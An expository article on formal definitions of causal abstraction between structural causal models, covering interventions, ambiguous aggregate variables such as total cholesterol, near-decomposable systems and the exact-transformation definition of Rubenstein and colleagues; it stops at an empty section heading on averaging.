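# Formal definitions of abstraction between structural causal models

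## What is a structural causal model, and what would it mean to abstract one?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical model of a system in which every internal variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. The equations also determine what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value, which makes the model causal rather than just a summary of data. Causal abstraction studies when an SCM with few variables correctly simplifies one with many. Causal modelling goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop its present form. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defined when SCMs at different levels of detail agree, and many later definitions build on this one.

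The question comes up wherever people reason about a large system through a few coarse quantities. Physicists describe a litre of gas by its temperature and pressure rather than the motions of some 10²² molecules, economists work with national totals, and neuroscientists average over the neurons in a brain region. Researchers who study neural networks already know every weight and activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explains that for them the open question is whether a short, readable algorithm is faithful to those details.

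### Variables, equations and contexts

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model (SCM) as having four parts. The first is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The second is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes. The third is a set of functions, called structural equations, one for each endogenous variable. Each function computes its variable's value from some of the exogenous variables and some of the other endogenous ones. The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

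A gas grill serves as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The exogenous variables are whether the gas is on the line (0 or 1), the position of the knob (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations do the rest:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

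One full assignment of values to the exogenous variables is a context. Take the context in which the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is down and the meat is on. The first equation gives a gas level of 3, the second then gives a flame of 3, and the third gives meat at 3, which means well done. This works because the model is acyclic: the variables have an order in which each one comes after everything its equation needs, so a single pass through the equations yields exactly one solution. (Models with feedback loops may have several solutions or none.)

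The equations determine the causal graph, which has an arrow from Y to X if Y is a parent of X. Geiger and colleagues define Y as a parent of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's equation returns. Gas level and Igniter are both parents of Flame, but Gas knob is not, because it affects the flame only through the gas level. The graph contains less information than the equations, since it would look the same if Gas level and Igniter combined by addition.

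A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. (A soft intervention replaces it with another equation, which need not be a constant.) Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of the knob and igniter. This is do(Flame = 1). In the context above, the gas level is still 3, but the flame is now 1 and the meat comes out rare. The intervention changes the meat but not the gas, because the equation that tied the flame to the gas is gone.

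Authors differ on whether an intervention may target an input. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) allows interventions only on endogenous variables. Geiger and colleagues drop the division between exogenous and endogenous variables and treat an input as an ordinary variable whose equation is a constant, which an intervention can overwrite. The difference is mostly one of notation, because a model that keeps the division can still allow interventions on an input X if it includes an exogenous U and the equation X = U, as many examples in this literature do.

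### Putting probability on the contexts

The model described so far is deterministic. Each context determines one state, meaning a full assignment of values to the endogenous variables. A probabilistic model adds a distribution over contexts, which is its only source of randomness, and the equations remain fixed functions.

The distribution over contexts turns into a distribution over states by an operation called the pushforward. Take a probability distribution P on a set A, and a function g from A to another set B. The pushforward of P under g, written g(P), gives each element of B the combined probability of everything that g sends to it:

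g(P)(b) = P({a in A : g(a) = b})

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two fair dice, U1 and U2, where an observer learns only the sum X = U1 + U2 and the difference Y = U1 − U2. There are 36 contexts, each with probability 1/36. The six doubles give Y = 0, so Y = 0 has probability 1/6 under the pushforward. An intervention changes the function but not the probabilities of the contexts, so the new distribution comes from solving the altered equations in each context and adding up the probabilities as before.

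The dice example also shows the difference between observing and intervening. If the observer learns that the sum X is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference Y is 0. If instead someone misreports the sum as 2, which is do(X = 2), the dice are unaffected and the probability that Y = 0 is still 1/6.

### Three layers of causal questions

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. Observational questions ask what seeing one thing tells us about another. Interventional questions ask what would happen if someone acted. Counterfactual questions ask how a past case would have gone had someone acted differently. A single SCM can be used to answer all three, and the answers can differ sharply, as in a medical model from Bareinboim and colleagues. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, and doctors tend to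 prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant in this model.

- Observational: of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not.
- Interventional: if everyone had to take the drug 25% would survive, and if nobody took it 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

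The drug looks good in the records because most people who take it would do well anyway, but giving it to everyone is harmful.

This matters for abstraction because a simplified model can reproduce every observed frequency and still be wrong about the effects of actions. For example, the same chapter gives another pair of models, both with two fair coins, U1 and U2, as inputs. In the first model, X = U1 and Y = U2, so X has no effect on Y. In the second, X = 1 exactly when the coins match, and Y = U1, except that Y is also 1 when X = 1, U1 = 0 and U2 = 1. Without intervention, this exception never occurs, since X = 1 requires matching coins. Both models therefore produce each of the four combinations of X and Y a quarter of the time, and no amount of passive data could tell them apart. Under do(X = 1), the probability that Y = 1 is still 1/2 in the first model, but it rises to 3/4 in the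 second because the exception can now occur.

Such pairs are the normal case. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM (all but a set of measure zero), the facts at one layer do not determine the facts at the layer above. Practical evidence points the same way. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) took ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are uncontroversial, deliberately broke some of the explanations, and tested over thirty measures of explanatory quality. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the sound explanations from the broken ones, and only when they also tested the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out.

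### Two routes to the same place

A definition of abstraction has to compare two models under intervention, a detailed model L and a simple model H. The comparison needs a function τ (tau) that maps each state of L to a state of H, and a function ω (omega) that maps interventions on L to interventions on H.

Usually τ discards information. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a toy example in which an economist wants to know the effect of a policy on recession, and merges five quantities into c + i + g + e − m, the textbook sum for gross domestic product. Many different economies share the same value of that sum. Similarly, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) points out that the exact firing times of all the neurons in a brain determine whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but the presence of the rhythm does not determine the firing times.

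With τ and ω in hand there are two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. One is to intervene in L, let its equations run, and simplify the outcome with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω, intervene in H, and let H's equations run. Beckers and Halpern put the central demand informally: the two routes must end at the same place. This is interventional consistency. For probabilistic models it reads

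τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i,

where P_L^do(i) is the distribution over L's states after intervention i, and the left-hand side is its pushforward under τ. The allowed interventions are simply those on which the definition requires L and H to agree.

Deterministic models permit a comparison one context at a time. Write L(u, i) for the state that L reaches in context u under intervention i, and let τ_U be a function translating L's contexts into H's. The demand becomes

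τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every context u and every allowed i.

This equation is the stricter of the two. Matching distributions guarantees consistency at the interventional layer, while matching states in every context also guarantees it for statements about what would have happened in a particular case. Méloux and colleagues therefore call it counterfactual consistency. They also stress that one high-level intervention can have several low-level counterparts, because τ merges states, and that H has to match all of them. The definitions in the literature differ mainly in what else they require of τ and ω, and in which interventions they allow.

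### Two causes and their sum

A very small example is enough to see the demand succeed and fail. In the low-level model, X1 and X2 are binary and each copies its own input, and Y adds them up:

- X1 = U1
- X2 = U2
- Y = X1 + X2

The high-level model replaces X1 and X2 by one variable S with values 0, 1 and 2:

- S = U_S
- Y = S

The translation of states is τ(x1, x2, y) = (x1 + x2, y). Rubenstein and colleagues use the same τ on a similar model with real-valued variables. For interventions, let ω map setting X1 to x1 and X2 to x2 to setting S to x1 + x2, and map "do nothing" to "do nothing".

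Under do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0), L's equation for Y gives 1, so the low-level state is (1, 0, 1), which τ maps to S = 1, Y = 1. Applying ω first gives the same result, because ω maps the intervention to do(S = 1) and H's equation then gives Y = 1. Under do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1), the low-level state is (0, 1, 1), which τ also maps to S = 1, Y = 1. Both interventions agree with do(S = 1) in every context because they override both inputs.

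The models also have to agree when there is no intervention. If U1 and U2 are fair coins, the pushforward under τ gives S the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and H matches L if U_S has this distribution. After do(X1 = 1), S is 1 or 2 depending on U2. No hard intervention on S produces that distribution, so do(X1 = 1) cannot be an allowed intervention.

Suppose the low-level equation is instead Y = 2·X1 + X2, with τ and ω unchanged. The table gives the high-level state that τ returns under each version.

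| Low-level intervention | Translated by ω | τ gives, if Y = X1 + X2 | τ gives, if Y = 2·X1 + X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | do(S = 0) | S = 0, Y = 0 | S = 0, Y = 0 |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) | do(S = 1) | S = 1, Y = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1 |
| do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) | do(S = 1) | S = 1, Y = 1 | S = 1, Y = 2 |
| do(X1 = 1, X2 = 1) | do(S = 2) | S = 2, Y = 2 | S = 2, Y = 3 |

The two middle rows of the last column are incompatible. Both interventions translate to do(S = 1), yet one makes Y equal to 1 and the other makes it 2. Any deterministic equation for Y in H gives a single value under do(S = 1), so it is wrong for at least one of the rows. A random equation that returned 1 or 2 with equal probability would match the observed frequencies for fair inputs, but it would still fail here because L gives Y = 1 with certainty in one case and Y = 2 with certainty in the other. One could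 restore the match by having ω send do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) to do(S = 1, Y = 2), but then the intervention would set Y directly instead of leaving H to predict it.

The abstraction fails in the second version of the example because Y no longer depends on X1 and X2 through their sum alone. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result for linear models with many causes and many effects, where the high-level model keeps only the average cause and the average effect. A sufficient condition is that every cause has the same total influence, meaning that its coefficients across all the effects add up to the same number. The totals are 1 and 1 in the first version but 2 and 1 in the second, where shifting a unit from X2 to X1 changes Y without changing S.

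A different τ, which defines S as 2·X1 + X2, would fix the second version by making the equation Y = S correct again. But this S takes a different value for each of the four settings of X1 and X2, so it doesn't merge any of them.

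## Why can intervening on an aggregate variable have no single effect?

Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets meant to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is thought to protect against it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both raise the total, but they have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to an invalid transformation from a model with both kinds of cholesterol to a model with only the total.

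Spirtes and Scheines (2004) named this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Theories of causal inference normally assume that the effect of setting a variable depends only on the value it is given, not on how it is set. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect.

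### Two risks at the same total

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give a version of the cholesterol case in which every variable except the total is 0 or 1. HDL and LDL each copy the diet X, except that each flips independently with probability 0.1. Heart disease Y is 1 if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and is 0 otherwise, but this result also flips with probability 0.1. Total cholesterol is TC = HDL + LDL. The risks under intervention follow directly:

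| HDL | LDL | TC | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10% |

The intervention do(TC = 1) leads to a risk of 90% or 10%, depending on which kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Observational data would show only the average. The two combinations with TC = 1 are equally common in the model, so half of the people at that level have heart disease, but 50% is the wrong prediction for both diets. If a share p of the participants in a trial reach TC = 1 through LDL, the measured risk will be 0.1 + 0.8p, so two well-run trials could report any two numbers between 10% and 90%. Merging the two combinations violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, which forbids an abstraction from merging values that have different downstream effects.

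### What a researcher can still infer

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, the risk is 40% when HDL and LDL are both low, 10% when only HDL is high, 80% when only LDL is high, and 30% when both are high. The average over their population is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" could lower the risk or raise it. They consider whether a researcher could report the effect as the whole range, an average weighted by prior probabilities, or "can't tell". They warn against reporting a single number with no sign that other numbers were possible, which is what a randomised trial on total cholesterol would produce.

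Someone who has never heard of HDL and LDL would have to detect the problem from data. To test whether this is possible, Spirtes and Scheines add two diseases. HDL causes Disease 1, LDL causes Disease 2, and the researcher measures both diseases, total cholesterol and heart disease. In these data the two diseases are independent of each other, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. A researcher who assumes that manipulations are unambiguous would conclude that total cholesterol causes neither disease, since otherwise the two diseases would be correlated through it. But this conclusion is false, because raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%.

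When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous manipulations, the false conclusion becomes "can't tell", and so do several others. The four measured variables give twelve questions of the form "does this variable affect that one?" The data are enough to answer six of them if manipulations are unambiguous, but only two if they may be ambiguous. Those two answers are that neither of the added diseases affects the other.

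In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% at a low, medium or high total, however the total comes about. Setting the total then has a single effect on heart disease, although its effect on Disease 1 still depends on the method. In the data, heart disease is now independent of the two other diseases among people with the same total. From this independence a researcher can infer, without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous, that setting the total to a given level would produce the risk of heart disease observed at that level.

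Methods for this kind of inference usually assume faithfulness, meaning that no independence in the data is due to a numerical coincidence. Here the independence holds only because two probabilities happen to be equal, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the assumption. They also have no general test for ambiguity. Their existing algorithm is unreliable in some variants, where the added diseases are correlated through another measured variable. The data contained a warning sign in every such case they examined, but they had no proof that this always happens.

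### Aggregates that settle down

Decades earlier, Herbert Simon had studied when it is safe to replace many variables with a few. In his example, a building's outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between offices within a room insulate badly. Offices in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms persist. One temperature per room is then enough if the first rapid changes don't matter.

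Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, made this precise for linear systems. Write the system as x′ = Px, where x lists the variables, x′ their rates of change, and P the coefficients. The system is nearly decomposable if

P = P* + εC,

where P* has non-zero entries only in square blocks along its diagonal and ε is small. Variables in the same block interact strongly, and variables in different blocks interact weakly. Each block first settles internally, almost as if the others did not exist, until its variables stand in fixed proportions. The blocks then move slowly towards an overall equilibrium while those proportions hold, and one variable per block is enough to describe this slow movement. Iwasaki and Bhandari (1988), in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, add a condition on speed: the slowest pattern of change in each block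 must die out more slowly than every other pattern in any block.

In some systems, the ambiguity also disappears after a short wait. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) treats systems that jump between states at random, with a matrix of transition probabilities. After a fairly small number of steps, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical. Each row belongs to one starting state, so where in the block the system started then makes almost no difference. Similarly, a given amount of heat ends up warming the whole room equally, whichever office receives it.

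But near-decomposability alone doesn't make every intervention on a total unambiguous. Iwasaki and Bhandari work through a model of four species in two blocks. In the first block, species a preys on species b, and the two settle at about 32% a and 68% b. Replacing them by their total y₁, and the other two species by y₂, gives

y₁′ ≈ −0.565·y₁ + 0.0017·y₂.

If someone sets y₁ to 1, the aggregate equation predicts about 0.95 at time 0.1. The original equations give about 1.4 if the initial total consists only of b, and almost 0 if it consists only of a. The aggregate equation is accurate if the intervention keeps the 32:68 split, but not if it changes the split. The heat example doesn't have this problem because the flow between offices conserves the total.

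Iwasaki and Simon carried this work over to causal models in 1994. Their method of causal ordering derives the direction of causation from the order in which one can solve a system's equations. To simplify a model, they aggregate nearly decomposable parts, assume that fast variables have reached equilibrium, and treat very slow variables as constants. This requires a wide gap between the fast and slow changes, relative to the period of interest. *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* (Weinberger, 2020) uses their models to examine the idealisations needed to describe a system at a single time-scale.

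In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the causal ordering depends on the time-scale. From moment to moment, greater depth raises the pressure at the drain, which raises the outflow. At equilibrium, the outflow must equal the inflow, so the ordering is reversed. The inflow determines the outflow, which determines the pressure (for a given drain), which determines the depth. The equilibrium model correctly predicts how opening the tap further will change the depth in the long run, but it wrongly implies that holding the water at a greater depth would leave the outflow unchanged.

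### Building the aggregate from its effects

Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona approached the problem from the opposite end. In causal feature learning, which they developed between 2015 and 2017, the effects come first and the aggregate follows from them. Let X be a detailed cause, such as an image or a weather map, and Y an outcome. Two states x and x* of the cause belong to the same class if

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x*)).

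The high-level cause is the variable that records the class. By construction, every way of setting it has the same effect on Y, so intervening on it is unambiguous with respect to Y. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* similarly groups two states of a detailed outcome together if they are equally probable under every intervention on X.

In Xia and Bareinboim's model, this rule produces a variable with two values, "LDL without HDL" and "anything else", rather than the total. In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, it merges nothing because all four risks differ. The result also depends on the chosen outcome. For Disease 1, only HDL matters, so the right variable would be HDL alone.

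A variable such as an image has too many states to test each one by experiment. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona therefore first group states with the same P(Y | X = x) into observational classes. They prove that for almost all probability distributions, states in the same observational class also belong to the same causal class. One experiment per observational class is then enough to find out which classes to merge.

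In 2016 Chalupka and colleagues tried the method on El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. The detailed cause was a map of east–west winds along the equator, and the detailed effect was a map of sea surface temperatures. Without using any record of past El Niño events, the method found a class of temperature maps that matched El Niño and another that matched its cold counterpart, La Niña. Clustering the temperature maps alone did not find El Niño. However, nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, and some unmeasured factor may influence both winds and temperatures. The classes are therefore observational, and the causal classes may be coarser.

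### What estimates for aggregates measure

Applied researchers seldom construct their aggregates this way. Economists routinely estimate the effect of a year of schooling, though the years differ in content and quality. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) examines what the estimated effect of one more unit means in such cases, including when researchers assign the underlying treatments at random.

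In Caetano and colleagues' running example, the aggregate D counts how many activities a child does out of homework, music lessons and sports. The estimated effect of a second activity is the difference in average outcomes, E[Y | D = 2] − E[Y | D = 1]. They prove that this difference is a weighted average of comparisons between particular bundles of activities. Some comparisons are congruent, which means the larger bundle adds one activity to the smaller one, as when homework and music are compared with homework alone. Others are incongruent, such as homework and music compared with sports alone, because the larger bundle doesn't include sports.

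The weights are not unique, so the same estimate can have quite different interpretations. If all bundles of the same size are equally common, one valid set of weights uses only the six congruent comparisons, and another uses only the three incongruent ones.

Sometimes no purely congruent reading exists. Suppose that 80% of the children with one activity do homework, and 80% of those with two do music and sports, with the other bundles at 10% each. At least 60% of the weight must then go to comparing music and sports with homework. If homework adds 4 points to a child's score and the other activities add 1 each, the average score is 3.4 with one activity and 2.6 with two. The second activity seems to do harm, although every activity helps. In terms of congruent effects, such reversals come from negative weights. For example, the effect of homework and music relative to sports equals

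(homework and music vs. homework) + (homework and sports vs. sports) − (homework and sports vs. homework).

The share of incongruent comparisons grows with the number of components. With three yes-or-no activities, 3 of the 15 possible comparisons between neighbouring totals are incongruent, and with five, 130 of 210 are. In Caetano and colleagues' analysis of real data on children's enrichment activities and skills, some estimated effects put at least 30–40% of the weight on incongruent comparisons, and estimates that excluded these were roughly twice as large. Researchers with data on the components can test for this ambiguity by comparing outcomes between groups with the same total but different bundles. Under random assignment, any systematic difference between the groups means that the total is ambiguous.

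When randomisation is impossible, many researchers rely on an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment but influences the outcome only through it. A well-known study used people's quarter of birth in this way to estimate the effect of education on wages. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out what the method estimates when the treatment is an aggregate A = Σ αⱼAⱼ of unobserved components. In a linear model, let δⱼ be the effect of the instrument on component j, and βⱼ the effect of that component on the outcome. The method then estimates

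Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ,

so a component counts for more if the instrument happens to move it more. A policy that raises A by one unit has the effect Σ βⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the average change it makes to component j. The two can differ without limit. Take two components with α₁ = α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, and an instrument that moves both equally. The estimate is 1.5. But raising A by one unit has an effect of 1 through the first component alone, 2 through the second alone, and 0 if the policy raises the first by two units and lowers the second by one. More data would not help, because the estimate only gets closer to 1.5.

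Tsao and colleagues identify two main conditions, either of which makes the estimate right. One is proportional aggregation, where βⱼ = ταⱼ with the same τ for every component. In the wage example, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise later wages as much as an extra year of high school. The other is that the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument does, which they regard as highly contrived.

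Researchers with two instruments can at least use the Sargan test to check whether both lead to the same estimate, as proportional aggregation implies. In simulations by Tsao and colleagues with 1,000 observations each, the test worked as expected when both instruments were strongly correlated with the treatment. When even one instrument was weak, the test rarely detected a violation at the 1% significance level. Passing the test doesn't establish proportional aggregation, because two instruments that move every component by the same amounts will lead to the same estimate regardless of the components' effects.

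## When do two causal models give consistent answers about interventions?

Whether an aggregate has a single effect depends on which interventions are possible. Rubenstein (2020) points out in *Advances in Latent Variable and Causal Models* that if diets could change only HDL, experiments on total cholesterol would have agreed, and researchers would have concluded that total cholesterol protects against heart disease. The 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues therefore treats the allowed interventions as part of the model. Its central definition, the exact transformation, specifies when two such models agree.

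### Models with a list of allowed interventions

In this version, an SCM also comes with a set of allowed hard interventions, including the null intervention ∅, which leaves every equation unchanged. The graph may contain cycles and the exogenous variables may depend on each other, but under every allowed intervention the equations must have exactly one solution with probability one. Interventions outside the set are exempt because the model does not cover them.

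Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. B1 and B2 record whether each bulb is shining, and L records whether there is light in the room:

- B1 = E1
- B2 = E2
- L = 1 if at least one of B1, B2 and E3 is 1, and 0 otherwise

The three exogenous variables are independent fair coins. Someone in the room can remove the bulbs but has no access to the switch, and the window has no curtains. The allowed interventions are therefore ∅, do(B1 = 0), do(B2 = 0) and do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0). The equations also determine the result of do(B1 = 1), but nobody in the room can carry it out. Each allowed intervention produces its own distribution. The probability of light is 7/8 if nobody touches the bulbs, 3/4 if someone removes one, and 1/2 if someone removes both.

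These interventions also have a natural partial order, in which i ≤ j if j includes every assignment in i and possibly others. For example, do(B1 = 0) ≤ do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0), because a person who has removed the first bulb can remove the second without putting the first back. The interventions do(B1 = 0) and do(B2 = 0) are incomparable, meaning that neither comes before the other. Any two interventions that set the same variable to different values are also incomparable, since carrying out one would mean undoing the other. The null intervention comes before all others.

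### The definition

Let L and H be two such models, and let τ be a function from the states of L to the states of H. Then H is an exact τ-transformation of L if there is a function ω from the allowed interventions of L to those of H with three properties:

- ω is surjective: every allowed intervention on H is ω(i) for at least one allowed intervention i on L.
- ω is order-preserving: if i ≤ j, then ω(i) ≤ ω(j).
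- τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i on L.

The third property is interventional consistency. Surjectivity adds that every intervention on H corresponds to a possible intervention on the detailed model L. Without it, H could include interventions with no counterpart in L, and interventional consistency would not constrain their effects.

Order preservation requires that i ≤ j implies ω(i) ≤ ω(j), but not the converse. If the converse also held, ω could never map two different interventions to the same one. Suppose that ω(i) = ω(j). Then ω(i) ≤ ω(j) and ω(j) ≤ ω(i) in H, so i ≤ j and j ≤ i in L, and therefore i = j. This would rule out abstractions such as the earlier example with the sum S, where do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) both have to map to do(S = 1).

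The definition requires only that some suitable ω exists, and τ can be any function. Geiger and colleagues instead define when a particular pair of τ and ω is an exact transformation, and they allow more general changes to the equations than hard interventions. Recent papers still use the original conditions on ω. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) assumes a surjective, order-preserving ω, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) constructs a partial order on its high-level interventions and proves that ω preserves it.

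For some choices of L and τ, no high-level model satisfies the definition. Applying τ to every distribution of L always yields a family of distributions over high-level states, but there may be no SCM that produces this family. A hard intervention other than ∅ holds at least one variable constant, so if all the high-level variables still vary after some low-level intervention i, ω(i) can only be ∅. In the sum example, do(X1 = 1) could not be an allowed intervention because it would have to correspond to doing nothing in H, which gives S a different distribution.

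### What the theorem guarantees

Rubenstein and colleagues use the definition to prove a theorem about causal consistency. Take an exact transformation and two allowed low-level interventions with i ≤ j. They give six distributions:

| | No intervention | After the smaller intervention | After the larger intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low level | P_L | P_L^do(i) | P_L^do(j) |
| High level | P_H | P_H^do(ω(i)) | P_H^do(ω(j)) |

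Moving right in the diagram means intervening, and moving down means applying τ. By the theorem, the diagram commutes, meaning that all routes from one cell to another give the same distribution.

The left half of the diagram, from the first column to the second, guarantees that the two models agree about the effects of an intervention. For example, one could predict the effect of heating a gas by working out the new motions of all the molecules and then computing the temperature and pressure. The left half guarantees that a model containing only temperature and pressure gives the same answer directly.

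The right half, from the second column to the third, concerns further interventions. If j extends an intervention i, then at the high level ω(j) extends ω(i) without conflicting with it. Reasoning in steps therefore works in both models, and the results agree after each step.

The definition makes the two distributions in each column match, so we only have to show that the high-level step from ω(i) to ω(j) exists. This follows from order preservation.

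The first column also requires ω to map "do nothing" (∅) to "do nothing". The definition doesn't list this condition, but it follows from surjectivity and order preservation. Because ω is surjective, some low-level intervention i has ω(i) = ∅. Since ∅ ≤ i, order preservation gives ω(∅) ≤ ∅, so ω(∅) = ∅ because no other intervention comes before ∅.

Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that, under this condition, the variables of H count as causes, not merely as functions of the real causes underneath. They argue that a claim such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only when the condition holds.

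### Matching distributions without matching order

Two examples show what can happen if ω is surjective and all the distributions match, but ω doesn't preserve order. Both use the low-level equations

- X1 = E1
- X2 = E2
- X3 = X1 + X2 + E3

and both allow only ∅, do(X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0). The high-level variables are Y1 = X1 + X2 and Y2 = X3, so τ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2, x3).

In the first example, E2 always equals −E1, so X1 and X2 cancel unless someone intervenes. The high-level equations are Y1 = F1 and Y2 = Y1 + F2, where F1 has the same distribution as E1, and F2 as E3. The allowed high-level interventions are ∅ and do(Y1 = 0).

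| Low-level intervention | Y1 according to τ | Y2 according to τ | Matching high-level intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 | E3 | do(Y1 = 0) |
| do(X2 = 0) | E1 | E1 + E3 | ∅ |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | 0 | E3 | do(Y1 = 0) |

Every distribution matches, but the interventions are reversed. The low-level model with no intervention corresponds to the high-level model with Y1 set to 0, and the low-level model with X2 set to 0 corresponds to the high-level model with no intervention.

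No other high-level model would solve the problem if E1 and E3 vary independently. After do(X2 = 0), both Y1 and Y2 vary, so this intervention must correspond to the high-level ∅. But the low-level ∅ must also correspond to the high-level ∅, and it produces a different distribution from do(X2 = 0). Removing do(X2 = 0) from the list of interventions solves the problem, because the equations Y1 = 0 and Y2 = Y1 + F2 then give an exact transformation.

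Requiring that ω map ∅ to ∅ isn't enough to avoid such cases, as the second example shows. In it, E1 is always 1, and E2 can have any distribution. The high-level equations are Y1 = 1 + F1 and Y2 = Y1 + F2, where F1 is distributed like E2, and F2 like E3.

| Low-level intervention | Y1 according to τ | Y2 according to τ | Matching high-level intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 1 + E2 | 1 + E2 + E3 | ∅ |
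| do(X2 = 0) | 1 | 1 + E3 | do(Y1 = 1) |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | 0 | E3 | do(Y1 = 0) |

The distributions match again, and not intervening at the low level corresponds to not intervening at the high level. But at the low level, a person who has set X2 to 0 can also set X1 to 0. The high-level counterparts of these two interventions are do(Y1 = 1) and do(Y1 = 0), which contradict each other because they set Y1 to different values. *Pragmatism and Variable Transformations in Causal Modelling* (Weichwald, 2019) gives the theorem's diagram for this case, with no arrow between the last two high-level distributions.

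All three of the high-level model's predictions are correct, so it is adequate for predicting the result of a single intervention. It would mislead someone planning a sequence of interventions, however, because it implies that the second stage requires undoing the first. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) omits the order-preservation condition from its version of exact transformation.

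### Simplifying in several steps

Exact transformations are transitive. If a middle model M is an exact τ₁-transformation of L, and H is an exact τ₂-transformation of M, then H is an exact transformation of L under the map that applies τ₁ and then τ₂. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this by composing the two intervention maps in the same order. The composed intervention map is still surjective and order-preserving, and the distributions match because they match at each step. They also check that renaming the variables is an exact transformation.

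Transitivity means that a modeller can simplify a large model in steps and only needs to check each step. Rubenstein and colleagues apply the definition to three kinds of simplification: leaving variables out, averaging them, and replacing a process in time with its equilibrium. The last can turn an acyclic model into one with feedback loops.

### Leaving variables out

The easiest variables to remove are those with no children, which appear in no other variable's equation, such as Meat cooked in the gas grill model. Removing it means deleting its equation and having ω drop it from every intervention. For example, do(Flame = 1, Meat cooked = 0) becomes do(Flame = 1), and do(Meat cooked = 0) becomes ∅. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the result is always an exact transformation, because intervening on a variable with no children doesn't affect the other variables.

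A variable with children is also removable if the model is acyclic and no allowed intervention sets that variable. In this case one substitutes its equation into the equations of its children. Removing Gas level from the grill model gives

Flame = Gas connected × Gas knob × Igniter,

and ω leaves every intervention as it is. (In cyclic models, this kind of removal needs extra technical conditions.)

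The restriction on interventions is essential. If someone could carry out do(Gas level = 1), Flame would be 1 whenever the igniter is down, whatever the position of the knob. No hard intervention on the remaining variables, Flame and Meat cooked, has this effect in general. As Weichwald notes, one can't remove a variable and still reason about the effects of intervening on it.

Removing a common cause can make the noise terms of the remaining variables correlated. For example, let X1 = E1, X2 = X1 + E2 and X3 = X1 + E3, with independent exogenous variables. Without X1, the equations become X2 = E1 + E2 and X3 = E1 + E3, whose noise terms are correlated because both include E1. The definition therefore has to allow exogenous variables that depend on each other, or the theorem about removing variables with children would be false.

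The two results justify the common practice of modelling only part of a system. A modeller interested in a few variables can ignore everything downstream of them, absorb intermediate steps into the equations, and treat upstream causes as noise. For example, a model of cholesterol and heart disease can leave out stress and other blood chemicals, provided that nobody uses it to predict the effects of changing them.

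### Averaging causes and effects

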